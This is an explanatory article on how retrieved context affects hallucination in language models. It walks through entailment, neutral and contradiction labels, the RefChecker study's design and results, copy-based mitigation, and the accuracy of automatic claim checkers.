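# How retrieved context changes hallucination in language models: claims that passages support, contradict or leave unsettled

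## What it means for a passage to support, contradict or say nothing about a claim

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by repeatedly computing which token is likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that govern this computation, to fit a very large body of text. The parameters end up storing a good deal of factual information, and researchers call this store parametric memory. A model can therefore give a footballer's year of birth without looking it up. The year may be right, but it may also be wrong and stated just as fluently, which is what most people mean by hallucination.

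In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search step finds passages related to the question, software pastes them into the prompt, and the model generates its answer from the question and the passages together. The pasted text, called the context, also lets a reader check the answer by splitting it into single statements, or claims, and comparing each one with the passages. A passage may support a claim, contradict it, or leave it unsettled.

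### How retrieval works

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and encoded each chunk as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. A second encoder turned the question into a vector of the same kind. The retriever scored each chunk $z$ against the question $x$ by the dot product of the two vectors,

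$$p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right),$$

and kept the few chunks with the highest scores. The generator, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, then received the question and a chunk joined into one input. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved chunks:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

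A chunk that matches the question well has more influence on the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler method, running an off-the-shelf search over Wikipedia and putting the result next to the question without changing the model. The purpose of retrieval has changed little since then. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes RAG as helping with factual questions beyond the training data, but requiring extra storage and computation.

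Language models still use their parametric memory when given retrieved text. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one question set. When the system generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it stopped relying on any particular document after the first token, and BART could complete the title from its opening words without retrieval. An answer written with passages in the prompt therefore draws on both the passages and the model's memory. Comparing a claim with the passages shows whether they support it, but not where the model got it.

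### Where the three labels come from

The labels are older than chatbots. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised a competition in "textual entailment", backed by the research network PASCAL, which they described in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*. Each entrant's program received a text and a hypothesis and had to answer true if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, and false otherwise. The organisers wanted ordinary reading rather than logical proof, so a very probable inference was enough. One of their texts describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The pair counts as true, even though he could in theory have died of his wounds the following year.

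A label of "false", though, can mean either that the text conflicts with the hypothesis or that it doesn't settle the matter. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) made this distinction part of the main task, with the labels entailment, contradiction and unknown. A notice that a drummer has died and "was 66" entails that he died at 66. A report of falling food prices contradicts the hypothesis that food prices are on the increase. A report that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp leaves it unknown whether four scouts died, since adults may have been among the dead. The software entered in the challenge averaged 51% accuracy with three labels, compared with 58% with two.

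"Unknown" became "neutral" in the datasets that researchers later used to train neural networks. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs collected from about 2,500 paid writers. Each writer saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The caption that might be true described puppies running to catch a stick.

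Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, extended the method to 433,000 pairs from ten genres of English, a dataset known as MultiNLI. Their definitions are the crispest of the lot:

- **Entailment:** the hypothesis is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true.
- **Contradiction:** the hypothesis is necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise is true.
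- **Neutral:** neither condition applies.

In all of these tasks the text comes with the claim, but fact-checkers have to find it first. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims, which annotators created by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. Other annotators then searched Wikipedia's introductory sections and marked each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral, except that each claim is judged against an encyclopedia instead of one passage. A program could reach the right label from the wrong sentences. The best baseline scored 50.91% on labels alone, and 31.87% when it also had to produce correct evidence.

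People disagree most about how to separate neutral from contradiction. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they might describe different boats. SNLI reduces this problem by having both sentences describe the same photo. FEVER's annotators faced a different version of it with the claim "Shakira is Canadian", where the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told them to choose "not enough info", although many readers would call the claim refuted, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world.

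SNLI's annotators had the most difficulty agreeing on the neutral label. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

In *REFCHECKER*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) extended the three labels to answers that language models gave with no context, with noisy passages or with an accurate document.

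### One passage, four claims

Suppose someone asks who Thierry Henry is, and the search step returns two sentences from an old copy of an encyclopedia:

> Thierry Henry, born in 1977, is a French former professional footballer. He is the manager of the French club Monaco.

The model then produces an answer with four claims: "Thierry Henry is a retired professional footballer who now manages Monaco. He won the World Cup with France in 1998 and was born in 1931."

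| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Henry is a retired professional footballer | Entailment | "Former professional footballer" in the passage means the same thing |
| Henry manages Monaco | Entailment | The second sentence of the passage gives him that job |
| Henry won the World Cup with France in 1998 | Neutral | Nothing in the passage concerns the World Cup, and a French footballer may or may not have won it |
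| Henry was born in 1931 | Contradiction | The passage gives 1977, and nobody has two birth years |

The passage is invented, but the 1931 birth date and the Monaco job come from chatbot replies that Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) printed in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*.

Whoever assigns the labels has to ignore what they already know. The World Cup claim is neutral against this passage, even though a football fan who knows it is true will be tempted to mark it as supported. Other cases are harder to label. The reply with the 1931 date also said that Henry played for England's youth teams. A reader who followed the Shakira rule would label that claim neutral, since being French does not strictly rule it out, while a looser reader would call it a contradiction. Both would agree that the passage does not support it. Software that assigns the labels has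 to handle the same cases and makes errors of its own.

### Support is one question and truth is another

A claim is faithful if the supplied context supports it. It is factual if it is true of the world. Henry's four claims fill all four combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passage** | Henry is a retired professional footballer | Henry manages Monaco |
| **Not supported by the passage** | Henry won the World Cup with France in 1998 (neutral) | Henry was born in 1931 (contradiction) |

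The Monaco claim is faithful to the passage but false. Henry did once manage the club, but he had left by 2021, and the passage is out of date. When a supported claim is false, the passage is usually outdated or mistaken. More rarely, the passage is correct but the inference from it is wrong, which can happen because the 2005 definition counts a very probable inference as entailment.

A contradicted claim can also be true. An answer saying that Henry no longer manages Monaco would have contradicted the passage and been correct. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They call this a hallucination, even though the Games were held in Paris. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives another example, in which the context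 gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the response gives the correct year, 1998.

When a document is wrong and a model gives the correct answer instead, whether that counts as an error depends on what the user wanted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarization might call this answer a hallucination, but a researcher in general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues argue that every evaluation should state which text or body of facts it checks against, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two of them conflict.

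Support is easier to check than truth because a person needs only the answer and the passage, not a trustworthy account of the world, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. This is a practical reason for measuring support, but an answer with a perfect support score can still be false if the passage is wrong.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Before RAG became common, researchers faced the same problem in automatic summarization, where the source is a single document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document did not support. They called it intrinsic if the system misused material from the document, and extrinsic if the system added material from outside it.

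One example is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection to run for mayor of London. One system's summary described his rival, Sadiq Khan, as a "former London mayor". Khan and the office of mayor are both in the article, but the system combined them wrongly, so the error is intrinsic. Another system dated the election to 2016. The article never gives the year, so the date is extrinsic, although it is correct.

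Later writers tightened the terms. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source cannot verify, which correspond to contradiction and neutral. The original definitions correspond less closely. The article about Goldsmith doesn't confirm that Khan had been mayor, but Maynez and colleagues applied their label without requiring the article to deny it. Bang and colleagues redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" as inconsistent with the context. Comparing two papers on extrinsic hallucination therefore requires checking that they define it the same way.

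Early studies seem to disagree about how often neutral claims are true. Maynez and colleagues had people assess one-sentence summaries that four systems wrote of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, most hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in summaries of articles from the same BBC collection. Of these items, 15.5% were unsupported but true, and nearly as many, 14.8%, were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm.

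Much of the gap probably arises because the two studies counted different things. Maynez and colleagues accepted a summary as factual only if everything in it was accurate, so one wrong name disqualified a summary even if its date was correct. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately, and also used a different summarization model. Even among the journalists' own summaries, Maynez and colleagues found that 76.9% contained unsupported material, presumably because the writers knew things that the article left out.

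The figures from Cao and colleagues also show how much a hallucination rate depends on the definition. The rate is 32% when every unsupported item counts and 2% when only items that misrepresent the document count. Most of the difference comes from neutral claims, which only some definitions include. Liu and colleagues, for instance, count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to the chosen reference, and treat "unknown" as a separate outcome.

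### Early evidence that retrieval helps

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues asked people to compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by BART alone and one by BART with retrieval. People judged the retrieval clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART-only clue more factual in 7.1%.

Shuster and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, applied the idea to open-ended conversation a year later. They used dialogues from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which two people chat about a topic and one of them can consult Wikipedia. The test topics had not appeared in the training conversations. Researchers from the same laboratory annotated 100 model responses. The annotators saw the conversation, the human reply, the knowledge behind that reply, and the retrieved document that shared the most words with the model's response. They counted a response as hallucinated if some of it was factually incorrect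 or "an admixture of ideas".

| System (all built on BART) | Documents retrieved | Responses with hallucination | Responses with some correct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | none | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

RAG-Token can draw on a different document for each token it generates. FiD-RAG encodes the documents separately and combines them before generating any text. Both cut the hallucination rate by more than two thirds, a drop far too large to be explained by a small sample or by raters from inside the lab. The effect of extra documents is less certain, but hallucination rose in both systems with 25 documents instead of five, and it more than doubled in FiD-RAG.

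The raters were asked whether claims were true, so the table cannot show how many claims the retrieved documents supported. The Monaco reply came from a system with retrieval, and Shuster and colleagues in effect judged its claim against the source. They did not mark it as false, because Henry still had the job when their copy of Wikipedia was made.

Another automatic test comes closer to measuring use of the source by scoring how much a reply's words overlap with the passage the human speaker relied on. BART scored 17.7 without any documents, 26.0 with five retrieved documents, and 61.2 with the human speaker's passage.

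## RefChecker: the same three labels with no context, noisy passages and accurate context

Shuster and colleagues tested BART with no documents, with retrieved documents and with the right passage. Three years later, Hu and colleagues, from Amazon and three Chinese research institutions, tested seven chatbots under much the same conditions. This time, people labelled each claim in the answers as entailed, neutral or contradicted.

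The RefChecker project ("Ref" stands for "reference") consists of a collection of answers labelled by people and a program meant to assign the same labels automatically. The main results are based on the human labels, so the program's many mistakes don't affect them.

### Where the questions came from

In the zero-context setting, the model received only a question. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google searches that annotators had paired with paragraphs from Wikipedia. A question alone provides no reference to check an answer against, so Hu and colleagues used the paired paragraph, which the model never saw. They chose Wikipedia because developers commonly train language models on it, so the facts should in principle be in parametric memory.

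The noisy-context questions came from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection that pairs each question with passages retrieved from the web. The passages went into the prompt before the question and also served as the reference.

For accurate context, Hu and colleagues used databricks-dolly-15k, a set of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. They picked tasks that supply a text and ask the model to summarize it, answer a question about it or extract information from it. "Accurate" here means largely free of irrelevant material, so a text with a wrong date would still qualify, and an answer repeating that date would count as supported.

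Each setting has 100 questions, and they are not typical. Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to screen out NaturalQuestions items that were vague, potentially harmful or likely to have a different answer next year, and items with a poor reference paragraph. From MS MARCO they took only questions for which an annotator had marked a passage containing the answer, so that the models would refuse less often.

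Hu and colleagues also selected for difficulty, keeping the 100 hardest of 1,000 randomly drawn questions in each setting. They tested the questions on four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, InstructGPT, Alpaca 7B and Falcon 40B Instruct. They then prompted Falcon to judge whether each answer, including its own, was fair according to the context. A question's hardness was the share of the four answers that Falcon rejected. Amazon Science's announcement, *New tool, dataset help detect hallucinations in large language models*, describes the examples as randomly sampled and omits this step. The reported error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions because of this selection.

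The four models above and three more (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat) then each answered all 300 questions, which produced 2,100 answers. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is not useful for choosing a model today. The study is still useful for its design, which applies one set of labels to the same models under three kinds of context.

### Splitting an answer into claim-triplets

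Before anyone could label the claims, somebody had to decide what counted as one claim. Hu and colleagues used triplets of subject, relation and object, the format in which databases known as knowledge graphs store facts. One model answer in the collection reads "Richard Mulligan played Mr. Kincaid on The Partridge Family." It yields two triplets:

- (Richard Mulligan, played role of, Mr. Kincaid)
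- (Mr. Kincaid, character on, The Partridge Family)

The character did appear in that series, but Dave Madden played him. A reader grading the whole sentence would have to call it wrong, but could grade the triplets separately and mark the first as contradicted and the second as entailed. Shorter phrases taken from the sentence would also separate the two facts, but phrases tend to overlap, so one mistake can count twice.

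Claude 2 extracted the triplets for the human annotators. Its prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to extract claims whether or not they were true. When people checked 30 sample extractions, 97.4% of the triplets matched the meaning of the original answer, and the triplets covered 94.5% of the answers' claims.

A more serious problem is that triplets omit information that doesn't fit into their three parts. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. The answer may have made the year clear, but the triplet leaves it out. Even a triplet that includes a date can be ambiguous. One example in the extraction prompt describes Tesla announcing its Optimus robot at an AI Day event on August 19, 2021, and one of the resulting triplets contains only the event's name and date. Tesla held a second AI Day in 2022. An annotator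 given a reference about the second event could reasonably mark the triplet as contradicted, although the original sentence was correct.

Triplets also lose the connections between facts. Suppose an answer states that a bridge closed in 2011 because of a flood. An extractor might produce one triplet about the closure and another about the flood, and both could be correct even if the bridge had closed for repairs. The project's documentation on PyPI, *RefChecker for Fine-grained Hallucination Detection*, describes the triplets as a sample of the facts in an answer that can miss events and the structure of an argument. Rates based on triplets therefore probably understate reasoning errors.

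### How people assigned the labels

Six specialists in language processing trained for the task and then labelled the triplets. They also flagged any triplet that distorted the answer it came from, and Hu and colleagues removed those. Hu and colleagues round the total to 11,000 triplets, and their counts for each setting add up to 10,733, or about five per answer.

Two people independently labelled 23% of the triplets and agreed on 95% of them. This percentage isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it can't be compared directly with the SNLI agreement scores, which are corrected and range from 0.60 to 0.77. Two people who assigned labels at random, using each label about as often as it occurs in this collection, would agree on about 45% of triplets. Correcting for this turns 95% into roughly 0.9, which is still very high. Training probably helped, and so did a format that showed annotators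 one small fact at a time.

In the noisy setting, annotators compared each triplet with several passages. They marked the triplet as entailed if at least one passage supported it, and as neutral if no passage supported or contradicted it. Under the instructions for the automatic checkers, a triplet is a contradiction only if at least one passage conflicts with it and none supports it.

### Computing the rates

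Suppose answer $i$ contains $C_i$ triplets, and $C_i^y$ of them have label $y$, where $y$ is entailment, neutral or contradiction. The rate of that label within the answer is

$$r_i^y = \frac{C_i^y}{C_i}.$$

In the PyPI documentation's example, three of ten claims are entailed, five are neutral and two are contradicted, so the rates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

Sometimes a model declines to answer, and the extractor then finds no triplets. Hu and colleagues count such an answer as an abstention. For a model that has given $N$ answers, the abstention rate is

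$$r^{\text{abstain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(C_i = 0),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The model's overall rate for a label is the average over the answers that do contain triplets:

$$r^{y} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{y}\,\mathbb{1}(C_i > 0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(C_i > 0)}.$$

Here is an invented model that answers three questions and refuses a fourth:

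| Answer | Triplets | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | – | – | – |

One of the four answers is an abstention, so the abstention rate is 25%. The contradiction rates of the other three answers are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which average to 20%. Their neutral rates are 0, 0.5 and 0.25, which average to 25%, and their entailment rates average to 55%.

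Of the 16 triplets pooled together, two are contradicted (12.5%) and six are neutral (37.5%). These shares differ from the averages because averaging gives every answer the same weight, so the one mistake in the two-triplet answer A counts heavily, while pooling gives the long answer B the most influence. Both measures are valid. The average shows how bad a typical answer is, and the pooled share shows how bad a typical claim is. RefChecker's software also offers a stricter rule, which labels a whole answer contradicted if any triplet in it is contradicted. Two of the three answers are contradicted under that rule.

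A model can also look much more reliable by refusing to answer more questions. If the model had also declined to give answer A, its average contradiction rate would have dropped from 20% to 5%, and its abstention rate would have doubled to 50%. Omissions have a similar effect because RefChecker doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out what the reference contains. The documentation warns that a model could score well with answers that are correct but useless.

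### The results

Averaged over the seven models, the contradiction rate was 25% with no context, 13% with noisy context and 6% with accurate context. Hu and colleagues report these averages in the body of their paper. They give the neutral counts only in an appendix, in an analysis of one of the automatic checkers. Dividing those counts by the number of triplets gives pooled shares.

| Setting | Mean contradiction rate per answer | Triplets | Neutral triplets | Pooled neutral share |
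|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero context | 25% | 3,319 | 1,818 | 55% |
| Noisy context | 13% | 3,420 | 436 | 13% |
| Accurate context | 6% | 3,994 | 368 | 9% |

The two percentages in each row use different weights, like the two calculations for the invented model, so subtracting their sum from 100 does not give the percentage of entailed claims.

The share of contradictions roughly halves when the models receive noisy passages, and roughly halves again when they receive an accurate text. Neutral claims drop by 42 percentage points at the first step and by less than four more at the second. With 100 questions per setting, a few unusual questions could move any of these figures by a point or two, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 25% against 6%.

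Contradiction rates fell from InstructGPT to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) to GPT-4 in every setting. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B Chat did better than ChatGPT throughout and better than Claude 2 with noisy context. The comparison with ChatGPT isn't quite fair, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was one of the four models whose failures determined which questions were kept, and Llama 2 was not. Selecting questions that a model has already failed makes that model look worse than one that had no part in the selection, which also inflates the improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4.

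### How much of the drop comes from context

Hu and colleagues conclude that context is crucial for factual answers. That's very likely true, but the comparison of 25%, 13% and 6% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the settings differed in more than context.

The questions also changed between settings. In the zero-context setting, models had to recall facts that people had searched for on Google. In the accurate-context setting, some tasks only required summarizing a paragraph, which gives models few chances to misremember a fact. Summarization has no zero-context version because there would be nothing to summarize. Some of the fall from 25% to 6% must therefore reflect easier tasks, but the study provides no way to tell how much.

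Choosing hard questions did not even this out, because it took the hardest tenth of each set of 1,000, and the hardest summarization tasks may still be easier than the hardest trivia. Falcon's judgments were also coarse. Four answers per question allowed only five possible hardness scores, so many questions must have tied.

The noisy setting was also easier than its name suggests, because every question had at least one passage that an annotator had marked as containing the answer. The models had to find that passage among less useful ones. Amazon Science says the retrieved documents in this setting "may or may not contain accurate information", but the models were never tested on a search that had failed to find the answer. Real search engines fail regularly, so the 13% doesn't cover one of the most common problems with retrieval.

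The biggest difficulty is that the neutral label doesn't mean the same thing in all three settings. When a model is given a document, a neutral claim is something the model added to it, but in the zero-context setting there was no document to add to. Suppose a model is asked without context who played Mr. Kincaid, and it correctly names Dave Madden and mentions that the series ran on ABC. If the Wikipedia paragraph covers only the cast, the second claim is neutral, even though it is true and the model's instructions didn't rule it out. The 55% therefore largely measures how much one paragraph leaves out, and the drop to 13% isn't evidence that passages eliminated three quarters of the models' inventions.

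The comparison also mixes support with truth. With no context, the Wikipedia paragraph stands in for the facts, so a contradiction usually means that the model got something wrong. When the model is given a text, a contradiction means that it departed from that text, which could itself be mistaken. The no-context figure is therefore closer to a measure of factuality, while the figures for noisy and accurate context measure faithfulness.

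One flaw may instead understate the benefit of context. A paragraph can contradict a claim only if it deals with the same subject, and in the zero-context setting the paragraphs left more than half of the triplets unsettled. Some of those must have been false, so the 25% contradiction rate probably underestimates how many claims were wrong. The true gap between answering from memory and answering from a text could therefore be wider than the contradiction rates suggest.

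In the noisy setting, a claim counts as entailed if one passage supports it, so the label doesn't show when sources disagree. Suppose one retrieved page dates the opening of a bridge to 1932 and another to 1937. An answer with either year would count as entailed, and so would an answer that gave both, though a user might want to know about the conflict. Longer lists of passages also make it more likely that at least one supports a given claim.

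A better test, which Hu and colleagues did not run, would use the same questions in all three settings. It could ask each of the 100 MS MARCO questions with no passages, with the full list and with only the passage containing the answer, then label all three answers against the same text.

In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) split 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each state a single fact. They then asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to describe the topic of each article, giving them 0 to 50 of its sentences. For the Boeing 717, a model might get four facts about engines and seating, followed by "With this information, tell me about Boeing 717."

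A program broke each response into single factual claims in the same way and tested whether the supplied sentences entailed them. A second program checked the claims that failed this test against an outside source. This method assesses support separately from truth and applies the same standard of truth however much context the model received. Hallucination fell as the amount of context grew, and easier questions can't explain the drop because the topics stayed the same throughout.

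The models still added facts that the context did not support. With ten supplied sentences, these made up 44% of the facts in the responses, averaged over the nine models. The share fell to 33% with 30 sentences and stayed there with 40 and 50. GPT-4o's response about the Boeing 717 repeated the supplied facts but added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers, which was not in the context.

| Supplied sentences | Share of response facts supported by the context | Share not supported |
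|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 44% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |
| 30 | 67% | 33% |
| 40 | 67% | 33% |
| 50 | 67% | 33% |

That is far more than the 9% of neutral triplets in RefChecker's accurate setting, and the difference is probably largely due to the request. "Tell me about" a topic invites a model to add information from outside the context, while a request to summarize a text does not. Tao and colleagues gave the models only true sentences on the right topic, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of irrelevant or misleading passages. The models could also produce much of the same material without the context, so a supported fact in a response may have come from memory.

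### Copying from the context

Hu and colleagues looked for features of a claim that go along with support, and found that triplets that copy more of their wording from the context are more likely to be entailed. To measure copying, they calculated the share of a triplet's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the context, then averaged the four shares into a copy rate. In one example, the context describes Google disclosing a cyberattack in a blog post on January 12, 2010, and the triplet reproduces "Google" and the date almost word for word.

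Part of this finding is close to automatic, because a claim made of the passage's own words has a good chance of matching the passage's meaning. But copied words can still combine into a false claim, as in the summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor. The finding is also a correlation, and simple facts may be easier both to copy and to get right.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, took the idea further. They measured copying with two formulas. If an answer has $|A|$ tokens and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fragments it shares with the context, then

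$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|^2.$$

Coverage, $\kappa$, is the share of the answer that is copied. Density, $\delta$, increases with the length of the copied fragments. If 12 tokens of a 20-token answer are copied, coverage is 0.6 whether the tokens are scattered or together. Density is also 0.6 if the 12 tokens are all separate, but it is 144/20, or 7.2, if they form a single run.

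RAGTruth is a collection in which people marked the unsupported words in answers from six models. On 839 of its questions, the models that copied more from the context had fewer marked words. Six models is a small sample, and the ones that copy most may differ in other ways. Long and colleagues therefore also ran a more convincing test, in which they changed the instructions and kept the model the same. One prompt had the model select relevant sentences from the context and put them in order without adding any words of its own. Another had it revise a draft until enough of the text was copied.

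With DeepSeek-V3, a prompt that asked for citations averaged 74.6 out of 100 for faithfulness across three sets of questions. The revision prompt raised this to 88.9 and the sentences-only prompt to 91.0. Automatic scorers produced these numbers. An answer assembled from the context's own sentences should score close to 100, so either the scorers missed some support or the model did not copy as cleanly as the prompt required. By the study's measure of fluency, the sentences-only answers read less smoothly, though the revised drafts read more smoothly than the answers with citations.

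But copying can't correct errors in a passage. A model that copied from the outdated encyclopedia entry would still output the claim that Thierry Henry manages Monaco.

### Did the unsupported claims come from memory?

When a model makes a claim that the text in its prompt doesn't support, a likely source is the model's parametric memory. Hu and colleagues tested this by turning each triplet into a yes-or-no question and asking the model that had produced it to answer yes, no or unsure without the context.

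Hu and colleagues then combined the reply with the human label. If the context contradicted a claim or left it unsettled, and the model answered yes, they took the claim to have come from memory. If the context supported a claim and the model answered no or unsure, the claim must have come from the context. If the context contradicted a claim and the model also answered no, the claim conflicted with both memory and context, so they suggested that the model had trouble processing the text.

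With accurate context, GPT-4-Turbo mostly kept to the text. GPT-3.5-Turbo relied partly on memory, which led to neutral and contradicted claims. Claude 2 sometimes added neutral claims that it was unsure about when asked about them separately. Llama 2 and Falcon produced claims that were unrelated to the context and conflicted with their own answers to the yes-or-no questions. Memory therefore explains only some of the unsupported claims, because a model can also make statements that neither the text nor its stored knowledge supports.

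A yes in this test shows only that a model accepts a claim when somebody suggests it, not that it originally drew the claim from memory. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would therefore appear to rely heavily on memory. When the context supports a claim and the model also answers yes, the test doesn't show whether the model used the context or its memory.

Every model produced more neutral claims with noisy context than with accurate context. Hu and colleagues also blanked out the relevant evidence in the reference to test the checkers, and found that these models, too, often assigned labels from memory.

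## How far automatic checkers can be trusted to assign the three labels

Six people labelled about 11,000 triplets for RefChecker. A leaderboard covering dozens of models needs far more labels than people can supply, so nearly all large-scale figures on faithfulness come from a program that judges claims. The program is usually a language model with its own parametric memory, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it checks.

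### From an answer to a verdict

A typical checker extracts claims from an answer, splits a long reference into pieces, compares each claim with each piece, and merges the results. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, work through an example with a four-sentence policy document:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
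3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

A chatbot's answer about the trial contains five claims. The checker RT4CHART splits the document into overlapping two-sentence pieces and has a language model compare every claim with every piece. In the table, E means entailment, N means neutral and C means contradiction.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Merged | Whole document |
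|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | C | C | N | C | C |
| Verification is not required | C | C | N | C | C |
| The trial lasts 14 days | N | E | E | E | E |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | N | N | N | N | E |
| The trial includes priority email support | N | N | N | N | N |

Splitting the document causes a mistake on the fourth claim. Its support comes from sentences 1, 2 and 4, but no piece contains all three, so every comparison comes out neutral. RT4CHART corrects this by comparing each claim again with the whole document. Hu and colleagues don't describe a second pass like this for RefChecker's smaller checkers, which receive the reference in pieces of roughly 200 tokens.

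Checkers also differ in how they merge results from passages that disagree. RefChecker counts a claim as entailed if any passage supports it. In RT4CHART's first merge, a single contradiction outweighs any support, so the same claim is labeled contradicted unless the second pass reverses the label. Two checkers could therefore agree on every comparison and still report different rates of entailed and contradicted claims.

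Many systems combine the claim labels into one verdict and flag the whole answer if any claim fails. Small error rates add up quickly under this rule. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of being flagged.

### Small entailment models and prompted language models

RoBERTa-NLI is a small model trained on entailment datasets including SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. It takes a text and a claim and outputs one of the three labels. AlignScore is a similar model that scores how well a claim agrees with a text. Both need little compute, but neither can process a long document at once.

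The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose model. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the question, the full reference and one triplet, and asked for a single word. They told the models not to use their own knowledge.

To compare the checkers, Hu and colleagues used the human labels as the answer key. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most claims in the noisy and accurate settings are entailed. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral reached 84.5% accuracy with accurate context while doing badly on the rarer labels. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a checker's uses of a label that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the claims with that label that it finds):

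$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. That version of Mistral had a macro-F1 of only 44.

| Checker | Zero context | Noisy context | Accurate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-NLI | 69.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.3 | 50.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| Claude 2 | 42.9 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Mistral with a trained classifier | 72.0 | 47.6 | 62.9 |

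The last checker feeds Mistral's internal activations to a small classifier that Hu and colleagues trained on entailment examples. No design performs best in every case, and a small model like AlignScore roughly matches GPT-4. Scores are lower with context partly because neutral and contradicted claims are rarer, so a few false alarms lower precision more.

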